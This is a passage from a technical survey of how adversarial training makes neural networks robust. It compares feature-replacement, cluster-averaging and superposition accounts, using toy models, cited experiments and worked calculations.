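### A conflict between the assumptions

The simulated robust accuracy calls for some caution because Li and Li measured it with PGD at a radius of 1.2, where no classifier can withstand every attack. By changing each coordinate by at most 1, an attacker can turn a robust patch of either class into the same patch, u₁ + u₂, and can make the non-robust patches identical in a similar way. The two classes then overlap, so the highest possible robust accuracy is about 50%.

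A stronger robust patch would remove this overlap, but an attacker could still add 1.2 of the wrong class's robust feature to all 16 patches. The network adds up its responses over the patches, so once its filters are large, the true robust patch would need a strength of more than about 20 to outweigh the attack. But clean training favours the non-robust features only if the robust patch's strength is below about 2.5, since 2.5³ is roughly 15. The same conflict arises with any number of patches.

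Li and Li's proof does not account for this perturbation. Its bound on the wrong classes' outputs covers how those classes' filters respond to the true class's features, but not to features that the attacker adds. The conclusion that the network withstands every perturbation depends on this bound, though the explanation of which features grow does not. The model therefore supports the replacement mechanism better than it supports the claim of robustness.

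### Tests on real images

Li and Li also tested whether robust features replace non-robust ones in image networks. They used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to make two new versions of each dataset. They matched the "non-robust images" to the features of a clean-trained reference network and the "robust images" to those of an adversarially trained one. They then trained other networks and measured their accuracy on both versions.

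The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The ℓ∞ radius was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the others.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on non-robust images | Accuracy on robust images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.6% | 0.0% | 88.1% | 44.6% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.4% | 94.4% | 39.5% | 69.2% |
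| CIFAR-10, clean | 95.7% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.3% | 45.1% | 10.9% | 67.9% |
| SVHN, clean | 96.8% | 0.2% | 73.9% | 65.4% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 92.0% | 58.6% | 35.5% | 77.0% |

In every case, adversarial training lowered accuracy on non-robust images and raised it on robust ones, as the theory predicts. But on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 81 points on the non-robust images, almost to the 10% expected from guessing, and rose by less than 7 points on the robust ones. The clean-trained network already recognised most of the robust images, whereas in the patch model clean training leaves the robust component close to its small starting value. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training seems mainly to make the network lose sensitivity to non-robust features, with only a modest gain in robust ones.

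Li and Li also used the reference networks to design attacks. They perturbed CIFAR-10 images so that a reference network's features would resemble those of an image from a chosen wrong class, such as a dog instead of a cat, and then tested the perturbed images on separate networks. Across four pairs of classes, perturbations designed with the clean-trained reference made a clean-trained network choose the wrong class 54% to 80% of the time. Those designed with the adversarially trained reference succeeded only 1% to 11% of the time.

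The first method succeeded against an adversarially trained network 0.3% to 15% of the time, and the second succeeded 2% to 26% of the time. Networks trained on clean data thus share weaknesses that adversarially trained networks mostly lack.

The problem with all these tests is that they define robust features using an adversarially trained network. If adversarial training changes different networks in similar ways, a newly trained network will respond well to images built from another network. The results would therefore be much the same whether the training had replaced whole features or purified them.

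Dense mixtures, for example, could explain the results on non-robust images. Researchers can alter an image to match a clean-trained network's features partly through small changes that act on the mixtures. A purified network would hardly respond to those changes, so its accuracy on the altered images would be low. Ilyas and colleagues did find that images in their control dataset tended to look more like the random starting image than like the image they were meant to match.

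Large perturbations can be inspected visually without a reference network. Tsipras et al. attacked CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ2 radius of 4.7, about 15 times the radius used in training. The resulting images often looked like members of another class when the network was adversarially trained, but like noisy versions of the original when it was clean-trained. Adversarially trained networks evidently respond more to patterns that people can see. But removing a dense mixture would also make the perturbations less noisy, so these images can't be used to distinguish the theories either.

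Tsipras et al. tested this more directly, in a setting where the features are known. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, using the pixels as features, and measured how strongly each pixel correlated with the label. Clean training gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, whereas adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Clean training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding less correlated pixels raised its clean accuracy but made it less robust.

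This is good evidence that adversarial training can discard whole features, although a linear classifier does so by reweighting them. For models that learn their own representations, the closest equivalent is the toy-model experiment in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, where the features that adversarial training drops are systematically the non-robust ones.

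## The view that merged features are separated

In the replacement theory, networks are fragile because some patterns in their data are fragile. But a network can also be fragile when every pattern in its data is robust, if it merges several of them into one feature. Adversarial training might then work by separating the merged patterns, so that each neuron detects only one. Theorists have proved that clean training merges features for one simple kind of data, but the evidence that adversarial training separates them is much weaker.

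### Data in clusters

The data model that Li and colleagues use has k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. One class might be "animal", for instance, with separate clusters for cats, birds and frogs. Each input is the centre of a random cluster j plus noise:

x = μ_j + noise

The centres are perpendicular to one another and have length √d, where d is the input dimension. The noise is standard normal in every coordinate. The label gives the class but not the cluster.

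Suppose d is 10,000 and there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class. Each centre has length 100, and any two centres are 141 apart. The noise also has length about 100, but it is spread over all 10,000 dimensions, so its component along any one direction is about 1. An input therefore has a component of about 100 along its own centre and about 1 along each of the others, which makes its cluster easy to identify.

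### Why a sum of centres is fragile

One way to classify these inputs is to add up the centres of class +1, subtract those of class −1, and use the result as the weight vector of a linear classifier:

s = y₁μ₁ + y₂μ₂ + … + y_kμ_k

Here y_j is the label of cluster j. For an input from cluster j, ⟨s, x⟩ is y_j·d plus some noise, because the other centres are perpendicular to μ_j. The vector s has length √(kd), so the distance from the input to the decision boundary is about

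d / √(kd) = √(d/k)

In the example, the output is 10,000 in size and the noise changes it by about 1,000, so the classifier almost never misclassifies clean inputs. But s has length 1,000, so a perturbation of length 10 can bring the output to zero. That perturbation changes the input by only 1 along each centre, about as much as the noise does. It has a larger effect than the noise because its 100 changes all push the output the same way, while the noise partly cancels out.

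A network can instead have a separate detector for each centre, with a threshold of d/2:

g(x) = Σ_j y_j·ReLU(⟨μ_j, x⟩ − d/2)

On a clean input, only the detector for the input's own cluster is active. The attack of length 10 lowers that detector's output from 5,000 to 4,900 and activates no others. To reverse the answer, an attacker has to turn off this detector and activate one from the other class. The shortest way is to move the input halfway to a centre of that class, a distance of √(2d)/2 = √(d/2), or about 71. Moving the input 50 directly away from its own centre can turn off the detector and leave the network without an answer. A classifier that picks the nearest centre avoids this problem and withstands attacks of length up to nearly 71.

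As in the sparse-coding model, the thresholds are essential, because without them an attacker can slightly raise the outputs of all 50 detectors of the other class at once.

| Classifier | Length of the shortest successful attack | With d = 10,000 and k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum of all the centres | √(d/k) | 10 |
| Separate detectors without thresholds | about √(2d/k) | 14 |
| Nearest centre | √(d/2) | 71 |

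Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proved that the critical radius is √(d/k) for a ReLU network that averages the centres and √(d/2) for one kind of network that separates them. (They use centres of length 1, so their figures are smaller by a factor of √d.) Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, added that no classifier can withstand a radius of √(d/2). If two inputs have the same noise but come from clusters of opposite classes, an attacker can move both to the midpoint between them, where any classifier must get one of them wrong.

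### What clean training finds

An early paper, *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022), proved that small perturbations of the training inputs fool the trained network when those inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. This condition requires fewer inputs than dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to clustered inputs, where the training set can be much larger and the attack also works on new inputs.

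Their proof begins with a known fact about two-layer ReLU networks trained with the logistic loss. Once such a network fits its n training examples well enough (an average loss below 1/n), further training by gradient descent with infinitely small steps makes the weights converge in direction. The limit satisfies the first-order conditions, a set of equations that any solution must meet, for this problem:

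minimise ‖θ‖² subject to y_i·f(x_i; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Frei and colleagues proved that every network satisfying these conditions classifies new inputs almost perfectly, but that a perturbation along s of length on the order of √(d/k) makes it misclassify almost every input. This holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights, provided that the training set has at least k·ln²(d) examples and each class has a fair share of the clusters. The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, works across inputs and across all such networks. The data do not make this vulnerability unavoidable, since a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example would withstand perturbations of order √d when the clusters are tight.

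This proof does not describe the individual neurons, but Min and Vidal conjectured that if a ReLU network's starting weights are tiny, its neurons end up pointing in only two directions, each toward the average cluster centre of one class. In their simulation with ten clusters, 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 neurons, the neurons that contributed most to the output pointed in those two directions.

Li and colleagues then proved the conjecture for a network with a frozen readout, and named the effect feature averaging. After enough steps of gradient descent, every neuron with a positive readout weight has approximately the weights

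w ≈ λ·(sum of μ_j/d over the clusters of class +1)

where λ is the same for all neurons. Neurons with a negative readout weight do the same for class −1. The network has a clean accuracy close to 100% and a robust accuracy close to zero at radii of the order of √(d/k). Both this theorem and that of Frei and his co-authors require far more than 10,000 dimensions for 100 clusters, so the worked example illustrates the geometry and not the theorems themselves.

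### How the average forms

As in the sparse-coding model, a neuron with a positive readout weight moves towards the class +1 inputs that activate it and away from the class −1 inputs that activate it. Its weights are random at the start, and the noise in the inputs has the same length as the cluster centres, so the neuron is active on some inputs from nearly every cluster. Even when the random weights point away from a centre by one standard deviation, about 16% of that cluster's inputs activate it.

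The first updates therefore add a little of every class +1 centre to the neuron's weights and subtract a little of every class −1 centre. If the starting weights are tiny, these updates soon outweigh them. The neuron is then active on almost all class +1 inputs and almost no class −1 inputs, so the updates keep adding every class +1 centre. The centres' shares of the weights stay nearly equal because a cluster with a weaker output has a larger loss gradient, so its centre's share grows faster.

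Simulations by Li and colleagues fit this account. Averaging persisted when they increased the number of examples from 1,000 to 50,000, when they doubled or halved the strength of the centres relative to the noise, and when they gave the centres unequal lengths. But it depended on a small learning rate and small starting weights.

The choice of optimiser can matter too. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) studies another arrangement of Gaussian clusters and proves that gradient descent learns a linear classifier, while Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, learns a nonlinear one that is closer to optimal.

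### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal found that a different activation function can prevent averaging even without adversarial examples. Their pReLU neuron outputs ReLU(⟨w, x⟩)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1), which is an ordinary ReLU when p is 1. Larger values of p weaken the neuron's response to inputs that are poorly aligned with its weights.

Early in training, a neuron turns towards the direction that gives the largest total response to the inputs of its class. Suppose a class has 50 clusters, there is no noise, and all vectors have length 1. A neuron aligned with one cluster's centre has a total response of 1 for any p. The average direction has a cosine of 1/√50, or about 0.14, with each centre, so its total response is 50 × (1/√50)^p, which is about 7 when p is 1, exactly 1 when p is 2, and about 0.14 when p is 3. The average direction therefore gives the larger response with an ordinary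 ReLU (p = 1), and a single centre gives the larger response when p is above 2.

Min and Vidal (2025) proved that clean training with p above 2 leads to an almost optimally robust classifier if the clusters are tight. The proof assumes that each neuron's weights already point clearly towards one cluster centre when training starts. Random weights in high dimensions don't meet this assumption, although training from them also worked in the paper's experiments.

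When Min and Vidal trained networks on real data, to tell odd from even handwritten digits, those with a larger p were more robust, but their neurons did not learn individual digits. Complete separation therefore can't explain the gain in robustness, though the larger p did make the hidden representations more varied.

### What finer labels do

Another way to prevent averaging is to tell the network which cluster each input belongs to. Li and colleagues trained a network with one output per cluster, then added up the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class to get a two-class answer. Training on an input from cluster j raises output j and lowers all the others, including those for clusters of the same class. They proved that each neuron converges to a single centre and that the network is robust at radii of order √d. The proof covers radii up to √d/10, which exceeds √(d/k) only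 when there are more than 100 clusters, but the true limit on the radius is probably much higher.

A network can fit finer labels without separating the features. Suppose the weights of the neuron for cluster j are the sum of all its class's centres plus an extra copy of μ_j. The neuron's response is about 2d to its own cluster and d to the other clusters of its class, so the network identifies every cluster correctly and has almost no loss. An attack of order √(d/k) still makes it misclassify inputs. Gradient descent happens to find the separated solution instead.

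A regression task can also call for separate neurons. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), the number to be predicted depends on the input's cluster. The paper proves that a two-layer ReLU network can learn this task, and the proof uses neurons that each specialise in one cluster.

Li and colleagues compared coarse and fine labels in several experiments:

- **Artificial data:** they used ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions, 1,000 examples and ten neurons. With two-class labels, each neuron was about equally aligned with all five centres of its class, for which the theory predicts a cosine of 0.45. With ten labels, each was aligned almost entirely with one centre.
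- **Features of photographs:** they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained a small network of 30 neurons on top of a ResNet-18 that had already been trained on CIFAR-10. Treating the average features of each original class as a centre, they found the same contrast. They found it again with 1,000 neurons on top of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.
- **Robustness:** they trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on the two-group version of CIFAR-10 and on odd and even digits. Those trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy on the two-class task under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

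The artificial data give the clearest evidence of merging. In the experiments on photographs, Li and colleagues averaged the weights of groups of neurons before measuring the angles, with three neurons per group in the first case and 100 in the second. If they grouped the two-class neurons arbitrarily, this averaging alone could make separate detectors look merged.

The robustness tests may understate the benefit of separation. They turned a ten-label network's outputs into a two-class answer by adding the raw outputs for one group of classes and subtracting those for the other, which resembles the detectors without thresholds in the table above. For the artificial data, the formulas give a critical radius of about 18 for the averaged network, 23 for separate detectors combined in this way, and 39 for the nearest-centre rule. It is also unclear whether separation caused the improvement in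 the deep networks, since ten labels give a network more information about each image whether or not it separates features.

### Does adversarial training separate the features?

No theorem shows that adversarial training separates averaged features in the clustered model. All the theorems above about what training finds concern clean training.

The adversarial loss favours separation. At a radius of 30 in the worked example, separate detectors with thresholds get almost every input right, while an averaged network gets almost every input wrong and so can't have a low adversarial loss. But gradient descent might not find the separated network, just as clean training fails to.

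Starting from a clean-trained network could make the search harder. Two neurons with the same weights, biases and readout weights receive the same updates, so they stay identical under both clean and adversarial training. The neurons of an averaged network are only nearly identical, so adversarial training might amplify their small differences, but this is unproved.

The direct evidence is one simulation by Li and colleagues, who applied PGD-based adversarial training to their artificial data with ten clusters. The network had 100 neurons and started from small random weights. Its neurons tended to separate the cluster centres, though less completely than with finer labels. The network was much more robust than one trained on clean examples with two labels, and slightly less robust than one trained on clean examples with ten.

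Training at an ℓ2 radius of 40 worked best, which is surprising because 40 is just above 39, the largest radius any classifier could withstand. This may be because the attacks used in training did not find the worst perturbations. The simulation shows that adversarial training can separate features when the data consist of perpendicular clusters, but not that this separation is why adversarially trained image networks are robust.

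*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) finds that features shared by several classes are typically useful for robust classification, which is a reason for caution about extending the idea to images. Wheels, for example, might help identify both cars and lorries. A neuron that detects one shared pattern is different from a neuron that merges several patterns, but both respond to more than one class. The clustered model can't represent this difference because its clusters share no patterns.

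### Averages and dense mixtures

Feature averaging and the dense mixtures of Allen-Zhu and Li produce similar attacks, because in both theories the fragile direction is the difference between the average inputs of the two classes. But the neurons are very different, as the two theories' worked examples show.

| | Averaged feature (50 centres per class) | Feature with a dense mixture |
|---|---|---|
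| Weights of a neuron | Equal amounts of all 50 centres | One large direction and a trace of nearly all the others |
| Cosine with a single pure direction | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Share of the squared weight to remove | 98% | 2% |

Merging even two equal features gives a cosine of only 0.71 with either of them, below the 0.8 in the purification principle. Comparing weights before and after adversarial training could therefore, in principle, distinguish separation from purification.

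Reweighting the features can't repair an averaged network either. If its biases are negligible, its hidden layer reduces each input to two numbers, which measure how well the input matches the average of each class. Inputs near different centres of the same class then produce nearly the same two numbers, so no readout weights can recover which cluster an input came from.

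## The view that fewer features share the same dimensions

In the clustered model, clean training merges patterns even when the network has enough neurons to keep them apart. Features can also overlap because a layer represents more of them than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Their directions in activation space then can't all be perpendicular, so a change in one feature affects the reading of others. On this view, attackers exploit the overlap, and adversarial training makes networks robust by reducing it. The evidence that superposition makes networks fragile is stronger than the evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition.

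### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and rebuilds it:

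h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′. Before the ReLU, the output for feature i is

‖W_i‖²·x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j)·x_j + b_i

The first term comes from the feature itself. The sum is the interference from the other features, and it is zero if their directions are perpendicular to W_i.

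The simplest case has two features and one hidden dimension. The network could represent only the first feature, or it could represent both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1), which Elhage and colleagues call an antipodal pair. With zero bias, the pair's outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When only one feature is active, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the network reconstructs both features perfectly. It makes an error only when both are active.

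If each feature is active 10% of the time, ignoring one of them gives an average squared error of 0.031, while the antipodal pair gives 0.003. The pair has the larger error once the features are active more than about 57% of the time. Superposition therefore suits sparse features. It also depends on the ReLU, because a linear autoencoder never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

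Elhage and colleagues found that as sparsity rose in larger networks, features first formed antipodal pairs, then pentagons and other shapes that fit more features into each dimension. These denser shapes produce some positive interference, which the network can suppress with a small negative bias.

### How small changes add up

On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, which keeps interference small, but an attacker can slightly change all of them. Suppose a network represents 100 features by directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions. The typical overlap between two directions (the root mean square of W_i·W_j) is at least 0.2, however the network arranges them. One fully active feature then adds about 0.2 to the reading of another, and a bias of −0.2 is enough to cancel that.

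Now suppose an attacker changes each of the other 99 features by only 0.05, raising those that overlap positively with the target feature and lowering those that overlap negatively. The effects add up to about

99 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 1

This is as much as a fully active feature would contribute. Even after the bias is applied, the network outputs a strength of 0.8 for a feature that is absent.

Superposition helps the attacker much more under an ℓ∞ limit than under an ℓ2 limit. Without superposition, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.05 could change the reading by only 0.05, so superposition makes the attack about 20 times as effective. The same perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 0.5. An attacker with that ℓ2 limit could change the target feature directly by 0.5, so superposition only about doubles the effect.

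Elhage and colleagues tested their autoencoders with ℓ2 attacks 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They also point out that more data may not reduce this vulnerability, because superposition can be the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited examples. Dense mixtures also let many small changes add up, but such mixtures arise even when the features are perpendicular.

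### Predicting the attack from the geometry

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to classifiers. In its artificial task, an input contains one or more numbers for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into m numbers, h = W_e·x, then computes a score for each class, z = W_d·h. Row w_c of W_d is the direction the network uses to score class c. The features are therefore known, and making m smaller than k forces them to overlap.

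To change the answer from a source class s to a target class t, an attacker has to raise z_t − z_s. A perturbation δ changes this difference by (w_t − w_s)·W_eδ. For a given ℓ2 length, the change is largest when

δ is proportional to W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

Each input number therefore changes in proportion to how far its own direction in the hidden layer lines up with w_t − w_s.

An example from the paper has three classes in two dimensions, with one input number per class. The network uses the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2 both to compress the input and to compute the class scores. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the three numbers in the proportions −1, +1 and −1.41, so the largest change is to the number for class 3, which is neither the source nor the target. If the third direction is (1, 1)/√2 instead, the best attack does not change class 3's number. Both networks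 fit three classes into two dimensions, but for a perturbation of the same length, the attack on the first shifts the score difference 1.41 times as far, so the effect of an attack depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

In trained networks, the perturbations that PGD found closely matched the formula. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random directions. But this match is weak evidence about superposition, because PGD follows gradients and the formula is the gradient of the score difference in any linear network, including one with perpendicular features.

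Removing the bottleneck is a better test. Stevinson and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded at any radius they tried. They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy at a radius of 0.2:

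| Hidden dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, robust accuracy is below 100% even though no attack succeeded, perhaps because inputs that the network misclassified before the attack also count as errors.

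These results show that crowding is enough to make a network fragile. But in this task, a linear network with enough dimensions can reproduce the labelling rule exactly, leaving an attacker nothing to exploit. A wider image classifier has no such guarantee. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that widening a layer adds capacity, which is different from removing overlap from a trained network of fixed width.

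The geometry also explains when attacks transfer. If two networks' directions differ only by a rotation, the networks have the same overlaps and the same best attack. When the input features were uncorrelated, networks from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations pushed every network towards the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

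### A bottleneck in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, with a bottleneck just before the readout. For each successful attack, they compared two lists with one number per class. The first is how strongly the perturbation pushes each class's score, according to the gradients at the pixels. The second is the push predicted from the readout alone, which is the overlap of w_c with w_t − w_s. They left out the source and target classes, where the two lists would agree by construction.

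On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the lists was 0.89 with a bottleneck of two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. In one attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car", the perturbation also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps. The correlation may fall with width partly because in a two-dimensional bottleneck every attack moves the activations within a plane, so almost any movement towards the target changes the other scores in a similar pattern.

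Stronger weight decay had a similar effect without an explicit bottleneck. It reduced the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

But widening the bottleneck hardly made the classifiers more robust. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, going from two dimensions to ten raised clean accuracy from 57.6% to 89.1% and robust accuracy only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues argue from this result that fragility isn't just a lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose with clean accuracy. Given how little robust accuracy rose, crowding in the last layer is probably not the main reason these classifiers are fragile. Superposition in earlier layers might be, but the experiment did not measure it.

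They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. They leave the effect of adversarial training on the features' geometry to future work.

### Adversarial training in the toy autoencoder

Gorton and Lewis studied that effect in the autoencoder from Elhage et al., with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions. They trained 30 networks on clean data, varying the share of active features from 100% down to 10%. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, although it dipped where the features formed antipodal pairs. They then trained new networks over the same range, with half the loss coming from adversarial examples. Each perturbation was a single gradient step whose ℓ2 norm was 10% of the input's, and training lasted 150,000 steps.

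They measured superposition by the number of features per dimension,

‖W‖²_F / m

where ‖W‖²_F is the sum of all the squared weights. A represented feature has a direction of length about 1 and an ignored one has length about 0, so the sum is roughly the number of features represented. (The formula in the paper divides by n, the number of features. This must be a slip, because the result could then hardly exceed 1, while the paper treats values above 1 as the sign of superposition.)

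At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension. In one pair of networks that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the average interference between different features was about twice as high in the non-robust network. Attacks on that network activated many interfering features at once, while attacks on the robust one activated about as few features as clean inputs did. In an earlier, brief experiment, Elhage and her co-authors also found that adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks whose length was 80% of the input's.

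Both of Gorton and Lewis's measures would also fall if adversarial training only shrank the weights. Shortening every feature's vector by 29% halves both the measured features per dimension and every overlap, but it keeps all the features at the same angles to one another. Adversarial training shrinks weights in this way in linear regression under ℓ2 attacks. Gorton and Lewis also report that the robust networks' features kept very similar arrangements, as shrinkage would produce. Ruling out shrinkage requires counting the features that disappear.

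### Are the lost features the fragile ones?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi does this count with the same autoencoder. The paper's explanation is that adversarial training drops non-robust features (those an attacker can reverse within the perturbation radius), which leaves more space for the remaining features.

Elimadi counts a feature as dropped if its direction is shorter than 0.01. When all 100 features were equally strong, adversarial training dropped more features than clean training at each of four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90. Shrinkage by 29% could not produce this result. But Elimadi chose this range because the effect is consistent there. At sparsities of 0.7 or less, both kinds of training dropped most features, and at 0.98 or more, both kept them all. The experiment cannot show that the dropped features are the fragile ones, because all the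 features were equally strong.

In a second experiment, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training then dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while clean training dropped none at the two highest levels.

The match is less surprising given the size of the perturbation radius, which is 10% of the average input length. Nearly all of that length comes from the strong features. At a sparsity of 0.9, a typical input has about three active strong features, each with a strength between 5.4 and 6, so the average length is about 9.4 and the radius is about 0.94. At a sparsity of 0.78, the radius is about 1.35.

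A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, and the weak features active in a typical input have a combined length of only about 0.5 at the higher sparsity and 0.7 at the lower. An attacker can therefore erase all of them at once, or add a false one more than four times as strong as any real one. Under such an attack, the network has little to gain from representing weak features, whether or not they share dimensions with strong ones. The experiment shows that adversarial training can discard features far smaller than the perturbation, but not that crowding plays any part in this. Using a layer with room for every feature would test whether it does. If adversarial training still dropped the weak features, lack of space could not be the reason.

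The threshold of 0.01 also makes the clean-trained networks hard to interpret. A feature whose direction has length 0.02 counts as represented, although it contributes only 0.0004 of its value to its own output. Some of the features counted as kept after clean training may therefore have been almost absent.

Elimadi further argues that the dropped features are the ones that interfere most. The paper's interference matrix is WWᵀ, a 20 × 20 matrix that compares hidden units. Overlaps between the 100 features are the entries of WᵀW, so the formula as printed cannot give a value for each feature. This may be only a misprint, but the paper also normalises the weights before measuring interference. A dropped feature's weight vector is shorter than 0.01 before normalisation, so its angles to the other features may mean very little.

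Dropping features reduces superposition, almost by definition. But these robust networks still represent 30 features at full length in 20 dimensions, or 1.5 per dimension, so some of the features must overlap.

### Sparse autoencoders as a measuring instrument

For real image networks, Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder as their proxy for superposition. Their autoencoders had eight times as many directions as the layer had dimensions and could use 8, 16 or 32 of them at a time. More superposition should raise the error, because the autoencoder has more features to learn, more of them are active on each image, and their overlap makes them harder to tell apart.

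Gorton and Lewis write that reduced superposition is their only hypothesis for the lower error in their robust ImageNet networks. Purer features are another possible explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li found in 2020 that images can be rebuilt from fewer features when those features come from a robust network.

Another possible explanation is a change in how the variance is spread over directions. Suppose a layer has 100 perpendicular features that vary independently, so there is no superposition. Eight fixed directions can capture only 8% of the total variance if every feature has the same variance, but 99.6% if each feature has half the variance of the one before it. The reconstruction error is very different in the two cases, even though the features don't overlap in either.

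There is some evidence that adversarial training has this effect. In the GPT-2 experiment, Elimadi also measured how quickly the variance falls from the strongest direction of the activations to the weakest. Across seven models, the fall became steeper as robustness increased. Elimadi presents this as confirmation that the robust models have simpler representations, obtained without using an autoencoder. The steeper fall also means that a lower autoencoder error need not reflect less superposition.

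It is unclear which image network Gorton and Lewis used. They call it a ResNet-18 but say that its four stages have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions, which match a ResNet-50. The stages of a standard ResNet-18 have 64, 128, 256 and 512. If the clean-trained and robust networks all had the same design, the comparison between them is still valid. But the width matters for comparing the result with other studies, because the effect of adversarial training on measured feature counts seems to depend on width.

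Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active on clean and attacked images. In the last stage, the average was 126 on clean images, 128 under a one-step attack and 351 under PGD. The increase under PGD is consistent with an attack that exploits interference, which should activate many extra features. But an attack through dense mixtures would also contain a little of many features, and an autoencoder may activate more features whenever its inputs differ from the activations it learned to reconstruct.

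### When the number of features rises

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses a different measure and reaches a different conclusion. It takes each autoencoder feature's share p_i of the total activation and computes the number of effective features,

F = exp(−Σ p_i·ln p_i)

If four features have equal shares of the activation, F = 4. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy models with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights.

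On tasks with two classes, adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value. If the training worked by reducing superposition, F should fall whenever a network of fixed size becomes robust. On tasks with ten classes, F often fell, by up to 60%, though it could also rise in wide networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. The gain disappeared when the researchers cut the network's width to a quarter.

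These results may be compatible with those of Gorton and Lewis, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and harder tasks tend to reduce F. But they count against the claim that robustness always requires fewer features. They are weaker evidence about overlap, because F measures how evenly activity is spread over features, not the angles between them. If F is below the number of neurons both before and after adversarial training, it can rise without any features having to share a dimension.

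The sparse-autoencoder studies therefore do not settle whether adversarial training makes real networks robust by reducing overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also describes as an open question whether reducing overlap at a fixed capacity can improve robustness while preserving task performance. Answering that question would require measuring the representation and the effect of attacks in the same experiment.

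## Is the change small, or are whole features lost?

Three accounts of what adversarial training does to features seem to contradict one another. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, it cleans existing features without removing any. In Li and Li's patch model, the non-robust features stop growing early and stay small. In Elimadi's toy autoencoders, adversarial training drops whole features, 70 out of 100 in one experiment. These accounts conflict partly because they measure different kinds of change.

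### Three measures of change

- Weight distance is how far the neurons' weight vectors move, measured for example by the cosine between old and new weights.
- Detectability is how well a new readout, trained on a layer's activations, can recover a feature. Researchers call such a readout a linear probe.
- Reliance is how much the network's answer changes when the feature changes and everything else stays the same.

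These measures can disagree, for example in the data model of Tsipras and colleagues. Its first coordinate matches the label y 95% of the time, and each of its 10,000 weak coordinates has mean 0.03y and variance 1. Suppose the hidden layer is a single linear neuron with weight 1 on the first coordinate and 0.005 on each weak one, and adversarial training sets the weights on the weak coordinates to zero.

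| | With the weak weights | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.2% | 95% |
| Robust accuracy (ℓ∞ radius 0.06) | 12.5% | 95% |
| Largest shift an attacker can cause in the output | 3.06 | 0.06 |

The network no longer relies on 10,000 coordinates that together predicted the label better than the first coordinate does. Yet the cosine between the old and new weights is 0.89, which exceeds the 0.8 threshold in the purification principle.

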